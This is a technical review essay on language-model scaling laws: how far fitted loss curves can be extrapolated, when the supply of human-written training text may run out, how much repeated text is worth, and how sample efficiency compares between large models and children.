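Gadre and colleagues estimated the four constants from five runs, with models of 11 million to 411 million parameters. They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The first model took about 300 times the compute of all five fitted runs together, and the second took about 240 times. The team reports that the law predicted both losses accurately.

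But the test was easier than a real forecast, because the researchers had picked the small models' designs from a search over 435 models, after dropping a group that did better than the general trend. They had also checked that the losses of the chosen designs extrapolated towards those of larger models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Marin, an open AI development project, trained its Delphi suite of models with a single recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. It registered in advance a prediction of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the model card for one of the smaller models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the largest run.

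This is strong evidence that a well-controlled series of runs can support a 300-fold extrapolation. But Delphi is also one of the four sets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that fits differed widely at that distance. The Marin team chose a good curve, but another team could have chosen one that matched the same runs equally well and extrapolated worse.

### Errors that grow with distance

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the Chinchilla form more systematically. They fitted it to low-compute runs, then used it to predict the losses of models of various sizes trained with more compute. Its typical error on the fitted runs was about 1%. On held-out runs, the error was about 6% when the largest of them used 64 times as much compute as the largest fitted run, and 9% when it used 1,024 times as much. (These percentages are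 approximate conversions from Huber losses.) On a different family of models, the held-out error was 4% when that ratio was only 6.

In their main experiment, the Chinchilla form predicted well up to a ratio of about 20 but clearly worse from 100 onwards. They saw a similar decline on Hoffmann's runs, where a law fitted to the runs that used less compute poorly predicted those with up to 50 times as much.

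Under the refitted Chinchilla law, increasing compute from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP lowers the loss by only 7%, so an error of 9% is larger than the entire improvement.

Li and Maddison propose an alternative based on a simplified picture of training. They represent the loss as the height of a bowl with infinitely many directions, each mattering less than the last. A model with N parameters can move along only the first N directions, so the rest contribute an error that training cannot remove. Along the N available directions, each training step moves the model closer to the bottom, quickly in steep directions and slowly in shallow ones, while random differences between batches of text push it partly back. Adding up these effects gives a loss that depends on N, the number of steps and the batch size.

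This model has eight adjustable constants, compared with Chinchilla's five. Its error on the low-compute runs was higher, at about 3%, but stayed near 3% on the held-out runs. It predicted well until the ratio reached about 4,000.

A close fit inside the range was therefore a poor guide to accuracy outside it. *Skaling* reports a similar result. On the full Farseer grid, the revived version of Kaplan's coupling had about half the Chinchilla form's error within the fitted range, but only 6% less error in the most distant extrapolation.

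The bowl model's estimate of the floor, or irreducible loss, depends on the training method as well as the text, so it doesn't settle the question of the floor. For the same type of model and the same text, the estimate was 1.12 with one optimiser and learning-rate schedule and 0.45 with another.

Chinchilla's form did poorly at 1,024 times and Delphi succeeded at 300, but the two tests were quite different. Marin's recipe adjusted the learning rate for longer training runs, and its forecast was for one run with a well-chosen model size. Li and Maddison used the same initial learning rate throughout and predicted results for models that were too large or too small for their budgets, as well as for models near the optimum. Their models had a context length of only 128 tokens, and their largest run used only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their result shows that the Chinchilla form can fail at these distances,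 but the distance at which it fails probably depends on the training recipe.

### The distance to 2035 and 2040

If the compute for a large run doubles every nine months, starting at the end of 2026 from the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2, it would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2035 and 10³¹ at the end of 2040. The table shows how far we would have to extrapolate a scaling law to cover such runs, depending on the largest run used to fit it.

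| Largest run in the fit | FLOP | Ratio for 2035 | Ratio for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-2 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4,100 | 420,000 |
| Top of Microsoft's ladder | 2 × 10²³ | 490,000 | 50 million |
| Hoffmann's largest isoFLOP budget | 3 × 10²¹ | 33 million | 3.3 billion |

Of the loss-prediction tests above, only GPT-4's covered a ratio as large as the smallest in this table. The Delphi and over-training predictions covered a ratio of about 300, and the main held-out test of the Chinchilla form ended at 1,024, where the form was already predicting poorly. Using Hoffmann's law to forecast 2035 means extrapolating more than 30,000 times further than that test did.

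If compute doubled only every 18 months, it would reach 64 times that of MAI-Base-2 in 2035 and about 650 times in 2040. Both ratios are within the tested range, provided that the forecaster can fit the law to runs as large as MAI-Base-2 and developers keep using similar training methods.

Even a test with the right ratio may examine the wrong part of the equation. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the reducible loss is 31% of the total at 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the top of Li and Maddison's range, but only 4% at the compute of MAI-Base-2. Tests on small models therefore mostly check how fast the reducible loss falls, while a forecast that begins at today's largest runs depends mainly on the irreducible loss, E. Estimates of E from different fits to Hoffmann's runs range from 1.46 to 1.89 nats.

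## When training text runs out under each form

A scaling law implies how much text a developer should train on, as well as how far the loss will fall. People write new text much more slowly than developers add compute, so under each law the best training run would eventually need more text than exists. Reaching that shortage takes millions of times more compute under Kaplan's law than under Chinchilla's.

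### Token demand under each law

When Kaplan and colleagues worked out where their trends cross, they gave the number of tokens in an efficient run as

D = 4 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.26

with C in PF-days. A budget of 10²⁷ FLOP is 1.16 × 10⁷ PF-days. Raising that to the power 0.26 gives 68.6, so the run needs 68.6 times 40 billion tokens, or about 2.7 trillion.

The same equation gives the compute at which demand reaches a fixed stock of text. Suppose the stock is 300 trillion tokens, a round figure somewhat below the best-known estimate. Dividing that by 4 × 10¹⁰ gives 7,500, and raising 7,500 to the power 1/0.26 gives 8 × 10¹⁴ PF-days, or about 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

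Chinchilla's rule of thumb is 20 training tokens (D) per parameter (N). Substituting N = D/20 into the compute formula C = 6ND gives C = 0.3·D², so D = √(C/0.3). A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore use 58 trillion tokens. A run would need a full stock of 300 trillion tokens at 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The table also includes the two sets of constants for Hoffmann's equation and the ratio Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2. The dates are based on the same assumption as before, that compute starts at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 and doubles every nine months. A developer that starts with ten times as much compute would run out of text two and a half years earlier in each case.

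| Rule | Tokens at 10²⁷ FLOP | Compute at which 300 trillion tokens run out | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's equation | 2.7 trillion | 7 × 10³⁴ | 2050 |
| Epoch's refit of Hoffmann's equation | 50 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | 2034 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2034 |
| Hoffmann's original constants | 137 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 2032 |
| MAI-Base-2's ratio, 625 per active parameter | 320 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 2030 |

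The date in the top row is not a usable forecast, because it corresponds to about 80 billion times the compute at which Kaplan's trends contradict each other.

The rows based on Hoffmann's equation differ because of small differences in its exponents. Dividing the formula for the best D by the one for the best N gives

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows. The ratio rises in Hoffmann's fit, where α is slightly larger, and falls in Epoch's refit, where β is slightly larger. When compute grows ten-thousandfold, Hoffmann's rounded exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 multiply the ratio by 2.4, while the refit lowers it by a fifth. Hoffmann's unrounded exponents multiply the ratio by only 2.2, which lowers demand at 10²⁷ FLOP from 178 trillion tokens to 137 trillion.

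Architecture can matter more than either exponent. A projection on the forum LessWrong, *on ai scaling*, considers a model that activates one parameter in 32 for each token, about the same share as MAI-Base-2. It puts the best ratio at perhaps 700 tokens per active parameter, allowing for repeated text and larger budgets. If that is roughly right, sparse models will run out of text years earlier than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests.

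### The argument that data had become the limit

In 2022, nostalgebraist compared the size and data terms of Hoffmann's equation and argued that data had become the constraint on language models.

By Hoffmann's constants, an infinitely large model trained on the same text as Google's PaLM would have reduced the loss by only 0.043 nats (PaLM's size term), while unlimited text would have reduced it by 0.168 nats (its data term), about four times as much. But developers were using far less text than was needed. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that the 530-billion-parameter model MT-NLG should have been trained on 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text, rather than the 270 billion tokens its developers used.

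The argument relied on Hoffmann's original fitted values, as Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* points out. With the refitted constants, PaLM's data term is 0.093 nats and its size term is 0.040, so the gap is smaller but still large. The conclusion was right for the models of the time, but not for every later one. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By Hoffmann's original constants, its data term is 0.072 nats and its size term is 0.085. Developers had found much more text, but it was still unclear how much was left.

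### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they substantially revised in 2024. They first expected high-quality English text to run out by 2024, as Muennighoff and colleagues report. The revised version moved the median date for using up all public human text to 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Later papers quote both 2026, the start of this range, and 2028, the median.

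Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text starting from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together these figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each gives a median of 510 trillion.

| Source | Median estimate, tokens | 95% interval |
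|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 trillion | none given |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 trillion | none given |

They then made two adjustments based on research published after their first version. Carefully filtered web text had turned out to train better models than hand-picked collections, so they counted 10 to 40% of the web as usable instead of restricting the estimate to books and similar sources. Models can also learn from the same text more than once, so they multiplied the result by three to five. Taking the middle of each range gives an effective stock of 510 × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens, at their median date. Under the 20-token rule, a run would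 need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to use it.

The demand forecast averages two projections. One starts from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and extends the historical growth of training sets, 2.4 times a year. The other applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to a forecast of compute. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run, the text would run out a year earlier.

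Published token counts have so far followed the historical trend closely. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. MAI-Base-2, at 50 trillion, is close to the 58 trillion that the trend gives for 2026. If training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year from there, they will reach 400 trillion tokens in late 2028 or early 2029. The forecast of the date has held up better than the accompanying forecast of compute. MAI-Base-2 used less than a two-thousandth of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and its token count is high because it was trained on unusually many tokens per parameter.

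New writing will barely change the date when training text runs out. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, which doubles the demand for text each year under the 20-token rule. The size of the existing stock matters more. The top of the interval for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom. Under the same rule, that is a 260-fold difference in compute, or six years of growth if compute doubles every nine months.

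### Repeating the same text

Before 2023, most developers of large language models used each document only once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how repeating data affects performance. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. One trained only on fresh text, while the other went through the same 44 billion tokens four times and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. The team found no meaningful difference in loss or benchmark scores between fresh and repeated text for up to four epochs, or passes through the data.

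Their scaling law replaces the number of tokens in Hoffmann's equation with an effective number. Suppose each repetition of a text is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the one before. Adding up the repetitions gives a geometric series, which levels off as later terms shrink towards zero. Muennighoff and colleagues approximated the sum with an exponential:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. The constant R*, fitted at 15.4, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is much smaller than R*, D′ is almost equal to the total number of tokens processed. When R is very large, D′ approaches U·(1 + R*), so repeating the text can make it worth at most 16.4 times as much as a single pass.

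They treated parameters in the same way. A model larger than the optimum for its distinct text has an effective size N′ that also levels off, with a constant of 5.3. The full law is

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.35 + 1,488/D′^0.35

Since 5.3 is less than 15.4, extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs. Under this law, most additional compute is therefore best used for more epochs. A test with 25 billion distinct tokens supported this. The model sized by this law had 27% fewer parameters and a lower loss than the one sized by Chinchilla's law.

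The ceiling of 16.4 depends heavily on the chosen form. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions to the same 182 runs. The table shows what three of them imply, in multiples of the original text, calculated from the published constants.

| Version | R² of the fit | Value of 4 epochs | Value of 16 epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeated data loses value | 0.74 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
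| Published exponential | 0.78 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Exact geometric series | 0.81 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |

The forms in the two lower rows fit about equally well and give nearly the same result at four epochs, but their ceilings differ by a factor of six. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the exponential because it was easier to interpret, and forecasters have used its constants ever since.

The four-epoch finding is the more reliable result for forecasting. Under the 20-token rule, processing four times as many tokens takes 16 times the compute, so training for four epochs postpones exhaustion by three years if compute doubles every nine months. The 400 trillion estimate already includes this extension.

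### Revisions since 2025

In the exponential form, repeating data can stop helping but never raises the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that this was wrong for extreme cases and excluded from their fit most of the runs in which loss rose. Kim and colleagues studied such cases using 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many epochs raised the loss of a 300-million-parameter model. Even when they tuned the number of epochs for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

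To describe this, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as fresh in Hoffmann's equation and then add a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The simplest penalty is

P·R·N/U

and a more flexible version is

P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

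where P, δ, γ and κ are fitted constants and δ no longer has its earlier meaning. In both versions, the penalty is larger for large models and small datasets. On the team's runs with repeated data, the exponential form had an R² of 0.58. The simple penalty raised it to 0.95 and the flexible one to 0.99.

The new law reverses the earlier advice on compute. Beyond some budget, it favors a larger model trained for fewer epochs. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the model chosen using the new law had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three epochs. It reached a perplexity (the exponential of its loss) of 17.7. The model chosen using Muennighoff's law, which had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven epochs, reached 19.3.

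Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the older law's base constants. Muennighoff's team had fitted these constants to Hoffmann's runs instead of its own, and they matched its own single-epoch runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the base, the constant for excess parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, so extra parameters lost almost no value and the recommendation reversed. The refit explains why the two equations disagree, but not why the smaller model performed better in Muennighoff's direct test, which used 50 times as much distinct text as Lovelace's largest test. The best split may depend on scale or training settings.

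The constant R* isn't universal either. Refitting the exponential form to different runs, Lovelace and colleagues obtained values from 7.8 to 38.7. Yan and colleagues suggest one reason for this variation, which is that larger datasets can be repeated more. They proved this for a simple linear model trained at a constant learning rate, where each epoch is worth about as much as fresh data until the number of epochs approaches the logarithm of the dataset size. They then trained a 300-million-parameter language model on 0.2 to 2 billion distinct tokens. The number of epochs at which repeated text was still worth 75% as much as fresh text was about

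0.80·log(U) + 5.21

with U in billions of tokens. Taking the logarithm as natural, this gives 4 epochs for 200 million tokens and 6 for 2 billion. For 100 trillion tokens it gives 14, but that is 50,000 times more text than in the experiment. Their theory also suggests that the effect may be bounded when the learning rate falls during training, as it does in most large runs.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found another problem with additive laws like Hoffmann's. In their experiments, with 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, a shortage of text hurt larger models more, as it does in Kaplan's equation and Farseer. Their law, which links model size and data, fitted these runs much better than Hoffmann's with the same number of constants, five.

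These results all concern repeating the whole dataset, and repeating only part of it can have different effects. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that loss is highest at an intermediate number of repeats, so repeating a moderately sized part many times does more harm than repeating a large part a few times or a tiny part far more times.

These laws give very different results at large scale. For example, the LessWrong projection for 2028 has a model with 3.5 trillion active parameters trained on perhaps 80 trillion tokens repeated 30 times. Under Muennighoff's form, those repetitions are equivalent to about 1,100 trillion fresh tokens. Lovelace's simple penalty adds 0.03 nats to the loss, while the flexible penalty, fitted to the same runs, adds 9 nats, which would make the model worse than random guessing. When the flexible form is fitted to runs with stronger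 weight decay, which keeps parameters small, the penalty falls to 0.002 nats.

The absurd 9-nat figure comes from the version with the best fit. That version's exponents make the penalty grow when model and dataset grow in proportion. This mattered little in the experiments, where the repeated datasets had at most 800 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the projected amount. Lovelace and colleagues caution that they can't confirm their exponents at the scale of leading models.

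### Other sources of tokens

Developers can also add material other than public human writing. In one of Muennighoff's experiments, replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower scores on language tasks. Doubling the data with code and then repeating the combined set four times would give eight times as many useful tokens. Under the 20-token rule, that is enough for 64 times as much compute, or four and a half more years of growth.

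Images and video would add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Even if each token converted from them were worth as much as a token of text, adding them all to the indexed web would multiply the stock by 4.2 and postpone exhaustion by about three years. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that these sources were too small to prevent a bottleneck. They estimated that, at their faster growth rate, private messages and closed social platforms would add about a year and a half, but they considered much of this text low in quality and its use a grave violation of privacy.

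Synthetic data, text written by AI models, has no comparable limit on quantity. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly the size of MAI-Base-2's training set. Villalobos and colleagues described the evidence on its value as mixed, because the output of models trained repeatedly on their own text can become less varied and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and synthetic data had already worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the shortage of human text.

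None of the laws above has a term for synthetic data. To include it, a forecaster would have to assume how many human-written tokens each generated token is worth. If that value stays well above zero no matter how much text AI models generate, D has no fixed limit and the exhaustion dates no longer apply.

### A wall or a slower slope

If the stock is fixed at 300 trillion tokens and developers use each token once, the text runs out at 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP under Hoffmann's equation with its original constants. After that, all additional compute goes into larger models. The table gives the reducible loss, in nats, with and without the limit.

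| Compute after the text runs out | Unlimited text | 300 trillion tokens, used once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 10 times | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 100 times | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 times | 0.014 | 0.032 |

Running out of text doesn't at first change how quickly the loss falls with added compute, because at the optimal split a little more compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes into parameters or data. The curve then gradually flattens towards a new floor, 0.031 nats above E. Repeating the text lowers this floor without changing the curve's overall shape.

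This limit seems mild because Hoffmann's equation leaves so little loss to remove at that scale. In Kaplan's law, an infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens has a loss of 0.85 nats, and each tenfold increase in text would lower it by another 20%, so a shortage of text would prevent large improvements. Under Farseer, a shortage would matter little, because the amount of data stops affecting loss as model size approaches infinity.

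The laws that include overfitting come closest to predicting a hard limit. In Bryant and Liu's equation, a larger model overfits more, so each amount of text D has a best model size, which grows as a power of D. Beyond that size, the lowest achievable loss rises, even with infinite compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lovelace's law behaves similarly, predicting that the loss for 100 million tokens will reach its minimum at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rise. A developer could stop at the minimum, so a forecaster can treat the predicted rise as a plateau.

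Baron and colleagues then showed that this minimum depends on how developers train. Lovelace's team had kept settings such as weight decay the same at every scale. When Baron's team adjusted the settings for scale and averaged the predictions of several models, the loss on the same amount of text kept falling past the supposed minimum, from 3.27 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP to under 3.20 at 10²⁰. Kim and colleagues also obtained a steady fall with stronger regularisation (methods that limit overfitting), though in their fits the loss still approached a floor set by the amount of text. The experiments therefore support a loss curve that flattens towards a limit better than one that rises again once compute passes some point.

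A flattening slope can still make a forecast loss unreachable. In the example with 300 trillion tokens, if compute doubles every nine months, the limit delays reaching a reducible loss of 0.040 nats by ten months and 0.035 nats by two and a half years. A reducible loss of 0.030 nats can't be reached at all, although with unlimited text it would be reached about four and a half years after the date when the 300 trillion tokens run out.

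## How much data a larger model needs

When text is scarce, a developer can still add parameters, and larger models usually learn more from the same text. A model's sample efficiency is how few training tokens it needs to reach a given loss. Each scaling law gives an estimate of this when solved for tokens (D) at a fixed loss (L) and model size (N). These estimates are fairly close for existing models but differ enormously for much larger ones.

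### The lower bound in Hoffmann's equation

Rearranging Hoffmann's equation gives

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

A larger model has a smaller size term, A/N^α, which leaves more of the allowed loss for the data term. With the rounded constants and a target of 1.9 nats, the two terms can total at most 0.21. If a model has fewer than 4.6 billion parameters, its size term alone exceeds 0.21, so it can't reach the target with any amount of text. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 109 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion needs 3.5 trillion, and one with a trillion needs 1.1 trillion.

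For an infinitely large model the size term vanishes, and the requirement falls to its lower bound:

D = (B / (L − E))^(1/β)

That comes to 0.57 trillion tokens, a sixth of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs. (The unrounded exponents lower the two figures to 2.2 and 0.36 trillion, but the saving is still a factor of six.)

The saving depends only on how much of the reducible loss comes from the size term. In a compute-optimal model, that share is β/(α+β) at every budget, so growing from the compute-optimal size to infinity always cuts the tokens needed by the same factor:

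(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is 8.5 with Hoffmann's constants, 7 with Epoch's refit, and 5 with the law for computer code. Under an additive law, therefore, increasing model size alone can reduce the data needed by at most a factor of five to nine, and this limit barely depends on whose training runs were used in the fit.

The ceiling exists because the data term doesn't contain N, the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues left N out because the known convergence rates for this kind of training don't depend on it.

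### Laws in which size and data interact

Before Hoffmann's equation appeared, Kaplan and colleagues compared learning curves for models of a thousand to a billion parameters and found that the larger ones reached any given loss after fewer tokens. They expected sample efficiency to keep improving as models grew.

Their two equations give very different savings. In the joint form, which puts N and D inside one bracket, the tokens needed are

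D = Dc / (L^(1/αD) − (Nc/N)^(αN/αD))

According to the joint equation from Kaplan's team, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 51 billion tokens to reach a loss of 1.9 on their text, and an infinitely large model needs 35 billion, a reduction by a factor of only 1.4. Their learning-curve equation gives a factor of 18 for the same change in size. The two differ partly because only the learning curves assume fresh text throughout. In the joint equation, models can reread text, which partly makes up for having fewer parameters. Kaplan's team also warned against trusting the learning-curve equation for very large models, because it doesn't hold at the very start of training, when such models would already be reaching the target loss.

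Both equations still have a lower bound. Farseer, in which the data exponent depends on model size, does not. Solving it for tokens gives

D = (B(N) / (L − U(N)))^(1/A(N))

and as N grows, the numerator shrinks while the room for data loss, L − U(N), expands.

Farseer's runs also allow a direct comparison of forms. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted an additive law to 324 of the 404 runs it took from Farseer's published data:

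L(N,D) = 1.542 + 331/N^(1/3) + 918/D^(1/3)

The table starts from a model with one billion parameters and 90 billion training tokens, and shows how many tokens larger models would need to match it under each law.

| Parameters | Tokens needed, Farseer | Tokens needed, additive law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 90 billion | 90 billion |
| 10 billion | 9 billion | 14 billion |
| 25 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion |
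| 100 billion | 750 million | 8 billion |
| 1 trillion | about 100 | 6 billion |
| Infinite | none | 5 billion |

The two laws differ by at most a factor of two up to 25 billion parameters, the size of the largest model Li and colleagues tested. At a trillion parameters, Farseer is already close to its absurd limit, in which data stops mattering. The additive fit also has a weakness, because it leaves out the runs with the highest loss, which its source describes as under-trained and which are the most informative about models trained on very little text.

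Within the range that researchers have tested, larger models need less data to reach a given loss. In one of Luo and colleagues' comparisons on code, a 6.4-billion-parameter model trained on 127 billion tokens reached a slightly lower loss than a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 567 billion. Both functional forms can fit that result. The belief that size alone will keep improving sample efficiency without limit also requires an interaction term that makes the need for data vanish as N grows.

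The best-fitting law for scarce text, Xu and colleagues' SoftQ, has an interaction term but still sets a minimum on the distinct data a model needs, however large the model is. SoftQ accounts for repeated text, and its error in predicting losses on their largest dataset, which they left out of the fit, was about a fifth of that of Hoffmann's form. It implies that reaching a loss of 2.90 nats takes 1.05 billion distinct tokens for a model with 257 million parameters, 0.40 billion for one with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.32 billion for an infinitely large one, so nearly all the reduction in data comes by 1.4 billion parameters.

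### Experiments with fixed data and ample compute

A developer with spare compute can use it for more than enlarging the model. Kim and colleagues also tested how far unlimited compute can replace data, using 200 million tokens. Their baseline, the standard recipe with its best model size and number of passes over the data, had a loss of 3.75 nats.

Their first change was stronger weight decay, to limit overfitting. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned together, the loss followed

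L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of the limit, so further growth is worth very little.

They then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and data order, and averaged their outputs. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. Earlier theoretical work offers a possible explanation, which is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, while separately trained models learn different ones.

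To express these gains as data, Kim's team calculated how much text the baseline would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Lowest loss (fitted limit in the last two rows) | Data saved at the limit | Data saved by the best model or ensemble trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

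The right-hand column is firmer evidence than the figure of 5.17, which relies on two extrapolations from fitted curves, first to an infinite number of models and then to infinite model size.

The gains carried over to three question-answering benchmarks, which the team ran only after choosing its recipes, and to further training of an existing model on mathematical text. In that training, an ensemble using 4 billion tokens did better than a standard run on 73 billion. The team also compressed an eight-model ensemble into a single 300-million-parameter model by training it partly on text from the ensemble. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

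The best ensemble took a great deal of compute to train. It had five models of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained for about 16 passes through the text. By the 6ND rule, the training used roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass through the same 200 million tokens. If compute doubles every nine months, it takes ten years to grow that much.

Whether the saving would last at larger scales again depends on the assumed functional form. Kim's team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law plus a constant to each recipe's losses. The exponents ranged from 0.23 to 0.24 and the constants from 1.89 to 1.96. If the exponents and constants are in fact identical across recipes, the data saving is the same factor at every scale. But by these fits, the baseline's loss at 100 trillion tokens would be only about 0.08 nats above its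 constant, so a difference of 0.07 between the constants could eliminate the saving or make it many times larger.

Work in 2026 has reduced data needs further at small scale. In the Slowrun benchmark, competitors train on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. By March, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on ten times as much data, according to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Xu's team added a second training task, predicting the next token with random parts of the input masked. They estimated that, when added to strong weight decay, this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data.

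Even that modest figure depends on the assumed law. For the runs with 200 million tokens, the same measured losses give a saving of 1.34 times under SoftQ, 1.06 times under Hoffmann's form and 1.47 times under a simpler coupled law.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) provide the best evidence that such savings shrink with scale, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text plus either repeats or paraphrases of it, and measured how many fresh tokens the extra ones were worth. The total value of the extra tokens levelled off in every case, sooner and at a lower level for larger models and for those with more text per parameter. By their fitted law, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition adds the equivalent of at most 14 times the original text for a 30-million-parameter model and 4 times for a 600-million-parameter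 one. Extended to 70 billion parameters, the law gives 0.6 times. Paraphrases lose their value even faster.

This conflicts with the constant saving in Kim's extrapolation, but the two studies used different methods. Qin's team trained no ensembles and tuned weight decay fully at only two model sizes, so its law describes the effects of repetition and paraphrasing more than the best use of unlimited compute. No experiment has tested strong regularisation and ensembling together on anything close to the trillions of tokens in a leading model's training set. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats both methods as alternatives to using spare compute to train a model first on data other than natural language.

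### The comparison with human learners

People learn language from far fewer words than any of these methods need. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report of a competition to train models on child-sized datasets. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same underlying study and estimates 100 million to 1 billion. MAI-Base-2's 50 trillion tokens are about 36 trillion words, which is 36,000 to 360,000 times the second estimate.

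Under Hoffmann's law, making a model larger could never close this gap. An infinitely large model that made one pass through 100 million words would still have a loss of about 3.8 nats. The Slowrun's factor of ten would also leave most of the gap. Because at least one physical system does much better, optimists conclude that current training methods are far from the best possible and that large gains in sample efficiency are still available.

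Children's learning also appears to follow a different kind of curve. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In its model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow as age to the power κ. If every exposure to a word counted equally, κ would be 1 and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The fitted values of κ were 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

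Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ clustered around 1. Each proportional increase in data removed a constant share of their reducible loss, as a power law predicts, whereas for the children that share rose with experience. He suggests that children speed up because their brains mature and because they use the language they already know to learn more. His curve fits can't separate these causes. If the second matters most, a training method that reproduced it could make the exponent rise with data, instead of staying constant as all the additive laws assume.

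In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes one such method, which is to train enormous networks on small, varied datasets with very high learning rates. He expects these networks to do badly until late in training and then generalise much as people do. He rates the idea "unlikely" to be right.

One objection to the human comparison is that evolution did much of the training, by shaping the brain's structure and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years before a child hears any words. But the human genome has about three billion base pairs, or less than 800 megabytes of information. That is enough to specify a good learning procedure but too little to hold anything like the contents of a large model. Engineers could in principle find an equally good procedure, though we can't tell from the genome's size how long that would take.

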